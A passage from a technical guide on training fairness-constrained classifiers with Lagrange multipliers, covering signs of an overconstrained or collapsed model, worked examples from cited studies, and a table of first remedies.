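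This distinction affects the choice of remedy. One way to stop a multiplier from overshooting is to reset it to zero as soon as the model meets the constraint. Sohrabi and colleagues caution that a noisy measurement can make the model appear to meet the constraint when it does not. Random variation in one batch could then reset a multiplier that is still needed.

A multiplier that keeps climbing while the gap stays above the tolerance is another sign of an overconstrained model. *Towards Constraint-aware Learning for Resource Allocation in NFV Networks* (2024), a paper about computer networks, shows that a multiplier can grow without limit when no solution satisfies the constraint. A constant predictor always satisfies limits on error-rate gaps, so a steady climb in a toxicity classifier suggests noisy measurements, a surrogate that cannot close the real gap, or an additional demand such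 as calibration. In the proxy-Lagrangian, where the weights add up to 1, the weight on the loss shrinks towards zero instead.

Collapse leaves several traces at once:

- The scores are almost identical. In the invented example their standard deviation is 0.29, and in a collapsed model it is close to zero. Scores also cluster when harm is rare, so the unconstrained model is the right comparison.
- The AUC is near 0.5, because a tie between a harmful and a harmless post counts as half a success.
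- The model flags almost no posts or almost all of them.
- The MCC is zero or undefined. Its formula divides by a product that includes the numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, so it becomes 0/0 when either number is zero. Some software prints this as 0.

If the model flags nothing but the AUC is still high, a lower threshold may be all it needs.

A collapsed model can score well on both accuracy and the fairness gap. Before Song and colleagues increased the penalty for missed defaults, their classifier missed every default. Only 6.7% of the borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicts no defaults is 93.3% accurate, and its recall is zero in both age groups.

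A less obvious case comes from Khatti and colleagues. On the census data, accuracy was 81.4% with a limit on differences in selection rates and 84.6% with a limit on a second measure, which they call "equal impact". With both limits it was 75.7%, and the model met both almost exactly. Predicting "low income" for everyone is 75.6% accurate on the same data, so the model with both limits was right about only 32 more of the 26,048 people, even though its drop in accuracy looks moderate. It may have predicted a high income for hardly anyone, or for many people and been wrong about nearly half of them. The MCC or AUC would help to show which.

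Every report on a constrained model should therefore include a row for the constant predictor, which costs nothing to produce.

### First remedies

| Symptom | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| The multiplier and the gap rise and fall in a regular cycle | Take smaller multiplier steps, or damp them with a PI controller or an augmented Lagrangian |
| The gap jumps about irregularly | Measure violations on more posts and update the multipliers less often |
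| The multiplier keeps climbing and the gap does not close | Loosen the tolerance or drop one of the constraints |
| The surrogate gap is within the tolerance but the real gap is not | Use a steeper surrogate with upper and lower limits, and base the multipliers on real errors |
| The gap is small on training posts and large on new ones | Stop training when the ordinary loss on held-out posts starts to rise |
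| The model flags nothing or everything, but the AUC is high | Move the threshold, then measure the gaps again |
| The AUC is near 0.5 and the scores are almost identical | Go back to the last tolerance that worked, and check the surrogate |
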